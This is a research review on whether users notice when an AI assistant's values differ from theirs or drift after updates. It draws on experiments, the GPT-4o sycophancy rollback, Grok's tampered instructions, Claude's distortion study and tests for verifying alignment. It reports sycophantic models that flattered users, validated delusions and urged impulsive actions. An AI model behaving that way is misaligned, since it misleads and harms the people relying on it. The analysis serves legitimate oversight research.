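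The label helped people choose better systems when most of the systems were good, but it did not change how often they delegated. Participants who could identify a good system with certainty still delegated only 58% of their decisions, so under-reliance was also a problem.

An assistant that changes with every update is a little like this market, because feedback on an earlier version may not apply to the current one. But updates usually leave much of a system's behaviour unchanged, so past experience should be more useful than it was in this market. Erlei and colleagues also note that their measure of quality leaves out alignment with human values.

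### Robots with different priorities

A few experiments directly vary how closely the AI's values match the user's. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, had 12 engineering students play a game in which they searched a town for threats. At each of 40 sites, an AI agent recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured robot first, which took longer but prevented injury. The student then decided which to do.

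The agent and the student each had a reward function, here a weighted sum of the two costs:

*R* = −[*w* × injury + (1 − *w*) × delay],

where *w* is the importance of avoiding injury. If an injury costs 10, the delay costs 4 and the probability of a threat is *p*, sending the robot is better when 10*wp* > 4(1 − *w*). These costs are invented, but they show how a difference in values appears in the agent's advice. A student with *w* = 0.8 wants the robot whenever the risk is above 10%, while an agent with *w* = 0.5 recommends it only above 40%. They agree at every site below 10% or above 40%, however different their priorities. A student who visited only very safe and very dangerous sites would never see the mismatch.

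Each student played with three versions of the agent. The first assumed that the student shared its fixed priorities. The second estimated the student's priorities from their decisions, but used them only to predict the student's behaviour and trust, and kept pursuing its own priorities. The third adopted the priorities it had estimated. On a questionnaire after each mission, students reported the most trust in the third version. They also agreed with significantly more of its recommendations than with those of either other version.

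So people can respond to a difference in priorities without anyone pointing it out, at least when they see every recommendation and know what they want. The students had rated the importance of health and time before each mission, which probably helped. But Bhat and colleagues measured trust and agreement, and did not ask whether students thought the agent had different priorities, so a student who disliked its advice might instead have thought it was bad at judging risk.

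The third version also learned from the student's actions, so students may have trusted it simply because it agreed with them more often. That was appropriate in this game because the student's priorities were the standard. In other settings, an agent that copies a user's choices could also copy careless ones.

In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat (2024) found in simulations that matching values mattered for trust when the task's overall risk was high. With human participants, adapting to a person's values during the task improved trust when the robot had started with a poor estimate of those values. When the initial estimate is good, adapting changes less, and users have less of a mismatch to notice.

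### From accuracy to values

Users very probably need feedback to adjust their trust on questions of value, as they do on questions of fact, because nobody can adjust to an assistant's bad choices without learning about them. But a user with settled values, like the thesis supervisor, can often supply the feedback herself by reading what the assistant did. Since she is usually right about her own values, she can learn about the assistant when she disagrees with it. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments could not learn from disagreement in this way. Their results without feedback may therefore understate how well users would adjust to choices they read, though not to choices they never see.

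Agreement is a less reliable sign, because a sycophantic assistant can agree with anything the user says. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most consistently associated with successful persuasion, even when they looked only at the adviser's opening message. They had not assigned flattery at random, so it may not have caused the persuasion.

No one has shown that an LLM could talk people out of a firm value as easily as out of a correct answer about physics. People may defer to a fluent explanation of a physical law and still reject an equally fluent argument for turning down a student in distress. Jones and colleagues doubt that their results extend to politics and ethics, where people's views are often part of their identity. Their participants also earned nothing for correct answers and had only five short conversations, all in one session.

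The finding that people reject single errors without doubting the adviser may or may not apply to decisions that reflect bad values. A user might take one callous decision as evidence of what an assistant is like and stop delegating at once. Or she might treat it as an exception, correct it and carry on, as participants did with false answers. No experiment described here tests which response is more common. Users who treat each bad choice as an exception could catch every one they see without ever checking the assistant's other decisions.

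## What records of deployed systems show

In most experiments so far, researchers kept the assistant's behaviour fixed. Companies change assistants that people already rely on, sometimes without announcing it, so records of deployed systems provide evidence on whether users notice drift as well as a constant mismatch with their values. These records are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody assigned users to particular versions, and few users had to say whether they had noticed anything.

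### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one such change. OpenAI trains GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, by scoring its responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. It also changed how the model handled memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

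OpenAI then tested the new version. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compared the ratings and usage of a small group given the new version with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the new version.

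The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI expected the update to seem fairly subtle and did not announce it proactively, so users had no particular reason to look for a change. Over the weekend the company monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

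Users probably deserve much of the credit for the quick reversal. OpenAI does not separate the effect of their complaints from that of its own monitoring, but in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it thanked everyone who spoke up, and the news site The Decoder described a massive backlash.

It is less clear how much the expert testers had caught. OpenAI says that the testers were more concerned about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But a New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and, according to three employees, set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who knew how the model was meant to behave noticed something that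 the A/B test did not pick up.

The testers' warning in April was one correct detection, and it reveals little about how often they raise false alarms. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, but it does not report how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If a tester finds every new version slightly off, the April warning was weaker evidence of a problem than it seems in hindsight.

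### Why the test group approved

The test group could like the update even though many members of the public complained, because an average rating can rise while a minority hates the change. Suppose 1% of users hate the flattery and everyone else likes the new version slightly better. In a test with 10,000 people, 100 would hate it and the average rating could still rise. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the same 1% would be five million people. These percentages are hypothetical. OpenAI does not say what share of users objected, and most of the public may have liked the update too.

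As in the laboratory, the measurements also tracked users' approval, which does not show whether they noticed the flattery. According to four employees cited in Khaleej Times, users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily.

Users could also compare replies once everyone had the update. A woman who is told that her business plan is brilliant can't tell from that reply alone whether the plan is good. If she sees the same praise given to twenty strangers' plans, she knows it is no evidence that hers is good. This would fit Rehani and colleagues' finding that people can recognise sycophancy when they read someone else's conversation, though nobody has shown that this is what happened here.

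OpenAI explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. That is a fair criticism of thumbs-up ratings, but it can't be the full explanation, because the backlash came within days.

The episode also suggests that people notice a sudden increase in sycophancy more easily than a high level of it. According to The Decoder, the version OpenAI restored also had sycophancy problems. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that in March, a month before the update, OpenAI's leaders received a stream of puzzling emails from people who were thrilled by their conversations with ChatGPT and said it understood them as no person ever had. These users had noticed something about the system but thought it was good. If OpenAI had added the same amount of flattery over ten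 small updates, it might have received more emails like these and far fewer complaints.

### Traces of influence in Claude conversations

Sycophancy does not always cause an outcry, so Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Anthropic employs two of the four authors. A small Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger Claude model rated the potential of each remaining conversation to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

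For beliefs, letting a wrong statistic pass counts as mild and confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe. For value judgements, a user who regularly asks the assistant to decide right and wrong gets a moderate rating, and one who trusts only its ethical guidance gets a severe one. For actions, the scale runs from asking "should I send this now?" to handing over many decisions across different parts of life. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

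| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The risk is concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

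The rates of severe cases are rough estimates. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of human ratings, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". More importantly, a rating of potential shows that a user gave the assistant an opportunity to influence them, but the assistant may have said exactly what the user already thought.

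Pushback is the most visible sign in a transcript that a user has noticed a mismatch, and it was rare. In conversations with at least moderate potential to distort value judgements, nearly all users asked for moral verdicts, such as whether they or their partner had behaved badly, and they mostly accepted the verdicts. Users resisted somewhat more often when the assistant told them what to do. Those who accepted a verdict may just have agreed with it.

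### Ratings before and after the act

Claude users can also rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs up. The share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, whether of beliefs, value judgements or actions. Laboratory participants also gave good ratings to sycophantic assistants.

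The researchers then looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, for example by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator, still gave above-average ratings. Most said they still held the beliefs and expressed no regret. But users who showed signs of distorted value judgements or actions gave ratings substantially below average. Some of them had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then written that "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

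A natural explanation is that users can see the consequences of their actions. Someone who sends a scripted message to her boyfriend finds out how he takes it, and she may then realise, in time for her next message, that she would never have put it that way. Events correct false beliefs less often, particularly when the user treats every new event as further proof of a plot, as in some of these conversations.

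However, the contrast is partly an effect of the method. The classifier used regret as one sign of distorted judgements and actions, so it would usually not have counted a user who sent a script that betrayed her values and remained pleased with it. People who expressed regret would be expected to give low ratings. For beliefs, the classifier could also count people who never realised that anything was wrong. The comparison therefore can't show that people detect distorted actions better than distorted beliefs. It does show that some people recognise a mismatch only after acting, and that others act on a falsehood and go on thanking the assistant.

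Such cases were rare in the December sample. About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs of distorted action, and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Sharma and colleagues consider these lower bounds, since someone who regrets a message a week later may never tell Claude. They found no confirmed case of distorted value judgement in that sample, so the low ratings for such cases come only from the feedback data, and probably from few conversations.

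### Approval and risk rose together

The feedback data also cover more than a year, during which the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025. Approval rose too, from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025. The product may well have been improving, since more capable models probably earned more thumbs up for ordinary work, but a company that tracked only approval would have missed the rise in potential distortion.

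The cause of that trend is uncertain. It coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it developed over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden increase. People also rated more conversations about personal topics over time, but that cannot fully explain the trend because the risk also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined with each generation of its models, which, if correct, makes the models a less likely cause.

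The study found a change over time but could not show whether the system or its users had changed. Having each successive model continue the same set of old conversations would isolate the system's contribution.

### Sudden and gradual changes in Grok

Detection can be easy, as it was with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. On 14 May 2025, someone changed the instructions for Grok on the social network X without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how, for a few hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one from a baseball podcast about a player's statistics. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI reversed the change and said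 the change had bypassed its review process.

Users didn't need to know their own values well to notice that something was wrong when an answer about baseball turned into one about South Africa. The replies also appeared on a public network, where anyone could read and share them. If the same instruction had affected only private questions about South African politics, it might have stayed in place much longer.

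In July, xAI itself changed Grok's instructions, telling it to assume that some media information was biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days, users complained that its answers leaned right, and Fortune (2025) cites one in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok then began calling itself "MechaHitler" and that xAI removed the directive on 8 July.

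The New York Times measured a less conspicuous shift by putting questions from an ideology survey to different versions of Grok and comparing the answers. By 11 July, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion (FlowingData, 2025). Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a user who noticed the new answers on taxes and concluded that Grok had become more conservative would have been wrong about many of its answers on abortion. The shift was also present three days after xAI had removed the directive, when a user might reasonably have thought the problem was fixed.

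Whether the July changes made Grok more or less aligned depends on the user. In June, Musk had objected to Grok's answer that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier than left-wing violence, and promised to fix it. The Decoder reports that after the change, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents. Musk had noticed that the earlier answer conflicted with his views, and the change moved Grok away from the views of users who had found that answer accurate.

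### Faults that looked like ordinary complaints

Even when users notice a real change, others may be unable to tell from their reports that it happened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes technical faults that made Claude's answers worse. This is evidence about quality, not values, but the detection problem is much the same. On 5 August, the company accidentally began sending about 0.8% of requests for one model, Claude Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a different purpose. Some users soon reported worse answers, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late August.

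By then two further faults had appeared. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which anyone would notice. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the first fault much worse. At its peak two days later, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. Complaints spiked, but Anthropic did not immediately link them to the traffic change. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began.

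The early reports were uninformative because too few requests were affected to raise the overall complaint rate much. Suppose, for illustration, that users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of faulty ones. With 0.8% of requests affected, the overall complaint rate is 0.992 × 2% + 0.008 × 20%, or 2.14%, which could pass for ordinary weekly variation. With 16% affected, it is 4.9%. The same arithmetic applies to values. If an update makes an assistant harsher only towards students who plead an emergency, complaints from the few users who notice will be lost among the unrelated complaints that arrive every week.

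Users' experiences also differed. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, while the routing fault was active had at least one request sent to the wrong servers. Later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too. Some users therefore had a run of poor answers while others had none, so their reports could conflict even when both were sincere.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in 2026 to three changes. The company had told users about one of them in the program itself: on 4 March, it reduced how much Claude Code reasoned by default. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices showing them how to change the setting back, but most left it alone, and the company restored the old default on 7 April. Perhaps most users hadn't noticed a difference, didn't mind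 it, or never got round to changing the setting.

A user-side analysis by Stella Laurenzo came closer to tracking an assistant through a change. According to InfoQ (2026), she examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms she reported closely match those in Anthropic's account, but the account does not confirm all her claims. A tendency to research before acting is more like a value than most measures of quality are, and it shows only when someone counts actions across many sessions. The audit measured the assistant's behaviour but did not establish when users noticed the change.

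### What complaints and ratings leave out

Complaints alone can't show how often users detect drift, because silence can mean that nothing was wrong or that nobody noticed. The well-known GPT-4o and Grok episodes are also a biased sample of changes in deployed systems, because a gradual change that nobody noticed would have left no postmortem.

Only some users leave ratings, and Anthropic thinks its feedback data probably overrepresents conversations that were unusually good or unusually bad. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user who dislikes one piece of advice in an otherwise useful exchange may still give a thumbs up.

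None of these company accounts or analyses includes responses from the same users before and after an assistant changed. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they could not see whether someone who accepted a verdict doubted it months later. They recommend interviews and analysis across several sessions to find out.

Companies already have some of what they need to measure detection. Anthropic could identify the users whose requests went to the wrong servers and compare how often they and unaffected users complained. These would be the hit rate and the false alarm rate, though the postmortem reports neither. For a change in values, a company could run an A/B test and ask a random sample from both groups whether the assistant had changed recently, and how. Reports of a change would count as hits from people with the new version and as false alarms from people with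 the old one. The survey would also reach people who would never have complained. The question would prompt people to think about changes, so the hit rate would probably be higher than in normal use. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether those who had noticed the change still did or had got used to it.

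## What diaries, interviews and questionnaires show

Transcripts and approval ratings seldom show whether users thought a system acted on their values. Researchers have also asked people directly, through interviews, diaries and a questionnaire. Nearly all of this evidence concerns a fixed mismatch between the system's values and the user's, rather than drift.

### A chatbot's picture of its users

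In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people (average age 23) chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Day's instructions were to talk like a curious friend and did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages about work, hobbies and worries. They also completed a standard 57-question survey that scores 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and care for nature, on a six-point scale.

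In a long interview, the researchers then showed participants what an LLM had inferred from their chats. Their method, the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit, covers how well an AI extracts people's values from conversation, embodies them by answering as the person would, and explains its conclusions.

In the extraction part of the study, participants explored a map of the topics they had discussed, along with the supporting messages. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that the map was accurate, though one pointed out that it will mostly reflect work for someone who talks mostly about their job.

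The test of embodiment comes closest to measuring detection. Participants read four AI-written answers to each of five questions and rated how much each answer was like them, without knowing how the model had produced it. Two questions were the same for everybody. The other three were questions that the participants themselves would ask a potential friend. These are the average ratings out of 6:

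| Basis of the answer | Wealth and responsibility | Community or individual freedom | Participant's own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| Participant's survey scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite of the participant | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants mostly found the opposite answers easy to recognise, but the style may have helped. In one published example, the model writes chatty sentences for the participant and stiff academic ones for the participant's opposite. Comparing the answers based on survey scores with those based on random values is fairer, since the model wrote both from a set of values. Participants rated the survey-based answers 0.9 to 1.3 points higher, or 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations. If the ratings are independent and follow bell curves, someone who read one answer of each kind would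 rate the survey-based one higher about 69% to 76% of the time. People can therefore sense a mismatch from a single paragraph, but not reliably. Some participants gave the random answers middling ratings because the answers were pleasant and general, and users might miss drift in a bland assistant for the same reason.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but only seven agreed that it can have them. The question was about AI in general and measured participants' beliefs. The model's guesses at participants' survey answers were only moderately accurate. About 64% were within one point of the participant's own answer, but two random answers on a six-point scale would be that close 44% of the time.

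### When the user's own account may be wrong

Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own survey answers and the other on the model's guesses at those answers. Five of the 20 thought the model's chart represented them better.

More than five participants may have been unsure which chart was theirs. If ten recognised their own and the other ten guessed, about five would have picked the model's. But some of the five who did pick it had good reasons. One had misread survey questions about leadership that the model had interpreted correctly. Another said that Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale, and that she might answer more like the AI if she took the survey again.

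A test that takes self-report as the truth counts every disagreement as the system's error, even when the user's report is wrong. Suppose a user's answers to yes-or-no questions reflect her values 80% of the time, an assistant's choices reflect them 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The two will agree in only 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the assistant will score 74% instead of 90%. In 69% of the disagreements, the user's answer will be the mistaken one. An assistant that repeated her answers would score 100%, although it would be right only 80% of the time. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* has the same problem to the extent that its participants' value profiles are inaccurate.

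However, the model's account can't simply replace the user's. After choosing a chart, participants could read the model's reasons for each answer, and some accepted them too easily. One man had rated a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 in importance. The model gave it 2 because he had never mentioned the subject, and after reading this he agreed that he just didn't think about it. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he holds because the explanation was fluent. Yun and colleagues see it as a case of automation bias. Another participant was harder to persuade. The model had inferred that he cared little about wealth, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch, and he thought this reasoning was "super forced".

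Researchers could instead look at what people choose. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared people's answers to a values survey with their choices in described scenarios and found that the two corresponded only weakly. But choices are not always the better standard. One participant who chatted with Day rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2. She thought the difference was fair, because she cares about nature but does little to protect it. If she wanted to book a holiday, an assistant that followed her survey answers might choose the train, and one that followed her past behaviour might choose a flight. Which assistant is misaligned with her depends on whether she wants help living as she does now or as she thinks she should.

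Researchers can measure how unstable a person's answers are by asking for the same decisions twice, some weeks apart and without an AI. Suppose a user gives the same yes-or-no answer both times in 85% of cases. If her slips are independent and equally common on both occasions, each answer reflects her settled view about 92% of the time. An assistant that always matched her settled view would therefore still seem wrong in about 8% of cases.

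### Noticing a mismatch in ordinary use

Nearly all of these participants also took part in a related study of whether Day seemed to have its own agenda. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 of the 22 participants in that study thought it did. Day did have programmed conversational goals, which the researchers later revealed, so these 11 could be counted as correct. But every participant used a version with such goals, so it is unclear how many would have suspected an agenda without them.

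The same work describes a rare case of someone noticing a change. One woman had built a warm relationship with Day in Italian when it suddenly forgot everything and switched gender, and she felt she had lost her "bestie". A change in priorities would be much harder to notice if the chatbot kept its memory and manner.

Diaries can record what people notice while they work. In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) defined misalignment broadly, as any moment when the AI's response did not quite fit the situation. They asked 12 researchers who used LLMs as research assistants to keep a "misalignment diary" for the two weeks before a workshop. For each case, participants recorded what they had asked for, what went wrong, what they did about it and whether that helped.

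Many entries described failures that had little to do with values, such as invented sources, incorrect quotations and code that ChatGPT called "bulletproof" but didn't work. Others came closer to a difference in values. A participant who asked for publications about movements against slavery got mostly American material. Another asked how to protect research participants from distress and got a reply suggesting that a study that left out people in a mental health crisis would not be true to their lived experience.

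Participants usually noticed that something was unexpected or uncomfortable, but did not at first name a value. In the workshops, they connected these moments to values such as research integrity, care for people and sustainability, though they often found this difficult. Users who notice a mismatch in values may therefore report it only as a bad answer, and a company could classify the complaint as a quality problem. These participants also knew their fields well, whereas someone new to research ethics might have followed the advice about people in crisis.

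Participants mostly responded to problems with small repairs, such as rewriting their instructions, adding examples or, in one case, using angrier wording. One person started a new chat so that earlier messages would not affect the answer. Others did not try to fix the problem, and one said they had no interest in learning how to write better prompts.

In the workshops, several groups also said that refusing to use the system was a legitimate response. This was clearest in a group concerned with research on vulnerable people, who saw withdrawal as a choice based on their values, not a failure to get the tool working. Participants in another group proposed a daily limit on use and a guide to help users consider whether they needed the model at all. These were mostly ideas about what people could do, so the study does not show how often anyone stopped using an LLM.

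Participants can only record what they notice, so a diary contains hits and perhaps some false alarms, but no misses. The few participants who reported no misalignment may have had a model that suited them, or they may have overlooked the problems. To estimate the misses, researchers could have a colleague from the participant's field read the complete chats and pick out other possible mismatches, then ask the participant which were real. Being told to look for misalignment probably also made participants more alert than usual.

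### A scale for perceived alignment

The diaries describe individual cases well but give no score for comparing one system with another. The Perceived Value Alignment Scale provides such a score. To develop the scale, Hegemann and colleagues reduced 1,429 questions from existing questionnaires to 274 general statements, of which seven experts judged 106 sufficiently relevant. They then had 607 people rate AI systems on these statements. Each person saw one of six scenarios, including a household robot, a photo editor and a medical robot that enforced its purchaser's health goals against the user's will.

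The researchers found two groups of statements that people tended to answer in similar ways. Responses from a separate sample of 259 people supported this division and led the researchers to drop two more statements, leaving 13. Eight measure value understanding, such as whether the system "knows why I prefer a certain action". The other five measure value manifestation, or whether the system's actions and results reflect what the user wants. All five describe failures, such as "led me away from what I wanted", so the researchers reverse their scores. The overall score is (*U* + *M*)/2, where *U* and *M* are the average scores for understanding and manifestation on a five-point scale.

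To test the scale, Hegemann and colleagues compared better and worse versions of two scenarios. In one, a self-driving car either waited for oncoming traffic before turning left or made a risky turn. In the other, a travel assistant planned a budget trip to London. One version planned it as requested, and the other chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The table shows how much higher the 658 participants rated the better version, in standard deviations:

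| Scenario | Manifestation | Understanding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Travel assistant | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.83 |

The scale distinguishes the two versions on average, but one person's low score would be only weak evidence that they had used the worse one. If scores for the two versions follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold is halfway between their averages, a low overall score would flag the worse version 63% to 66% of the time and the better version 34% to 37% of the time.

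Manifestation changed more than understanding in both scenarios, which supports treating the two as separate. But the manifestation statements are all negative and the understanding statements are all positive, so people who tend to agree with any statement would score high on understanding and low on manifestation. Some of the difference between the two may therefore come from the wording. The understanding statements also cover whether the system understands things "as a human would" and whether it and the user have "similar identities", so an assistant that served its user perfectly could score low because it seemed like a machine.

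These scenarios also don't show that people can distinguish a difference in values from a mistake. The assistant that planned a trip to the wrong London had misunderstood the request, though its ignoring the budget looks more like a difference in priorities. The scenarios didn't include the thesis assistant, which understood the request and turned it down for a reason its user would reject. The researchers also didn't measure the participants' own values, and someone who likes assertive driving could reasonably feel that the risky car matched their values better.

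The scale can therefore be a valid measure of perception without being accurate about the system. It is valid if scores are high when people feel that a system understands them and acts on their values, and low when they don't, even if they are wrong, so a sycophantic assistant might score very well.

Hegemann and colleagues suggest comparing scores over time, which could help in studying drift, but familiarity alone might raise the scores. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations; for others, it had a profile of them from a survey; and for the rest, it had no information about them. People came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful and felt closer to it, but this depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The study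 did not measure perceived value alignment. If that also rises with repeated use, a rising score would be weak evidence that an assistant had learned what its user cares about.

### Comparing perceived and actual alignment

To find out whether perceived alignment follows actual alignment, researchers would have to give the scale to people using systems whose values are known to match theirs to a given degree. Participants could first decide many everyday cases, such as whether to grant a request, without an AI, and decide them again a few weeks later. The researchers would keep the cases that each person decided the same way both times, then build assistants that make that person's choice in 95%, 80% or 60% of them.

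The researchers would have to check this match against the assistants' choices, not their descriptions of themselves. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), models that rated themselves higher on a trait sometimes showed less of it in their behaviour.

Each participant would use one assistant for a month, complete the scale every week and mark any decision they would have made differently. The marks would provide hit and false alarm rates. Participants would need to see plenty of decisions, since the 95% assistant would seldom depart from their choices. Half of the assistants would also explain themselves in a warm, personal way. The researchers could then fit

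*S* = *a* + *bm* + *cw*,

where *S* is the score on the scale, *m* is the actual match, and *w* is 1 for a warm assistant and 0 otherwise. If *b* is close to zero, users' impressions are no guide to the match. If *c* is large, a sympathetic manner is enough to make an assistant seem aligned.

The same study could test for drift if some of the 95% assistants fell to 80% halfway through, without warning, while the others stayed at 95%. Familiarity should affect both groups, so a difference between their scores would show how much users had noticed the change. At the end, participants would decide a new set of cases alone, as would people who had not used an assistant. If the users' decisions had moved towards those of the altered assistant, a steady score could mean that their values had drifted with the assistant's.

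## Tests and disclosures meant to reveal a system's values

Someone who uses an assistant every day sees only the cases that happen to come up. A test can focus on cases where an assistant with different values would choose differently, and a developer can tell users what the system favours. Researchers have tried versions of both approaches with human participants. Their experiments concern a fixed mismatch between the system's values and the user's, so these aids would reveal drift only if users repeated them.

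### A driving test for values

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for a short set of questions, like a driving test, that a person could put to any agent to check its alignment. They count an agent as exactly aligned if everything it does is among the best options under the person's reward function. An approximately aligned agent can fall short of the best options by up to a chosen amount.

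Their method assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the thesis supervisor judges a request for an extension by how much it would help the student (*h*) and how far it would depart from her rules (*d*). Granting the request is worth

*ch* − *rd*,

where *c* is the weight she puts on care and *r* the weight she puts on consistency. Refusing is worth zero. If her weights are *c* = 3 and *r* = 2, she decides four invented requests like this:

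| Request | *h* | *d* | Value of granting | Her choice | An assistant chooses the same if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family emergency | 4 | 2 | 8 | Grant | 4*c* > 2*r* |
| Flu | 2 | 2 | 2 | Grant | *c* > *r* |
| Clash with a holiday | 1 | 2 | −1 | Refuse | *c* < 2*r* |
| Forgotten deadline | 1 | 4 | −5 | Refuse | *c* < 4*r* |

Each choice puts a linear constraint on the assistant's weights, but two of the four constraints are redundant. If *c* is more than *r* and less than 2*r*, both weights must be positive, which implies the constraints from the emergency and the forgotten deadline. The supervisor therefore needs to ask only about the flu and the holiday. In larger problems, Brown and colleagues use linear programming to find and drop constraints that the others already imply.

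An assistant with *c* = 1 and *r* = 3 would refuse both the student with the family emergency and the student with flu, so either question would expose it. Only the question about flu would expose an assistant with *c* = 2 and *r* = 3, which would grant the emergency request but refuse the one for flu. Close calls are more informative than obvious cases. In Bhat and colleagues' robot game, for example, agents with different priorities gave the same advice at very safe and very dangerous sites.

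Passing the test guarantees agreement only on the kinds of request used to build it. An assistant with *c* = 6 and *r* = 5 would pass, but it would refuse a fifth request with *h* = 3 and *d* = 4 that the supervisor would grant. Brown and colleagues prove that two test environments can be enough to verify approximate alignment across a family of environments, but this requires a tester who can design both freely and see everything the agent would do in them, and nobody has that kind of access to an email assistant.

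### Why a language model strains the assumptions

The guarantee also holds only if the agent is rational, meaning that all its choices maximise a single reward function. Without this assumption, an answer about one student with flu implies nothing about the answer for the next student. Brown and colleagues show that if a tester can only watch what an agent does, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment, because a misaligned agent can pass by luck.

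Trhlik and colleagues found that LLMs' choices shift with the kind of text they are writing, so the assumption of rationality fits them poorly. An assistant might say in a quiz that it would grant a deadline extension for flu, then refuse one when drafting an email. Testing it on realistic emails would help, although a long conversation or a stored memory could still change its choices later.

The tester also has to know which features matter. Suppose the assistant favours well-written requests, so its reward includes a term *pq*, where *q* is how polished the email is and *p* is the weight the assistant gives to polish. If both test emails are of average quality (*q* = 0), the assistant passes whatever *p* is. It could then turn down students with clumsy English, and the test would not detect this. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be complex and that a system could learn them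 from data. They add that robots can sometimes detect that a feature is missing and ask for it.

Finally, the user has to answer consistently. If each answer has a 92% chance of reflecting her settled view, a six-question test has about a 39% chance of containing at least one mistake. The chance may be higher, because people are probably least consistent on close calls, which this method tends to keep. Brown and colleagues can drop questions whose two options the user values almost equally, but this also lets agents with slightly different values pass.

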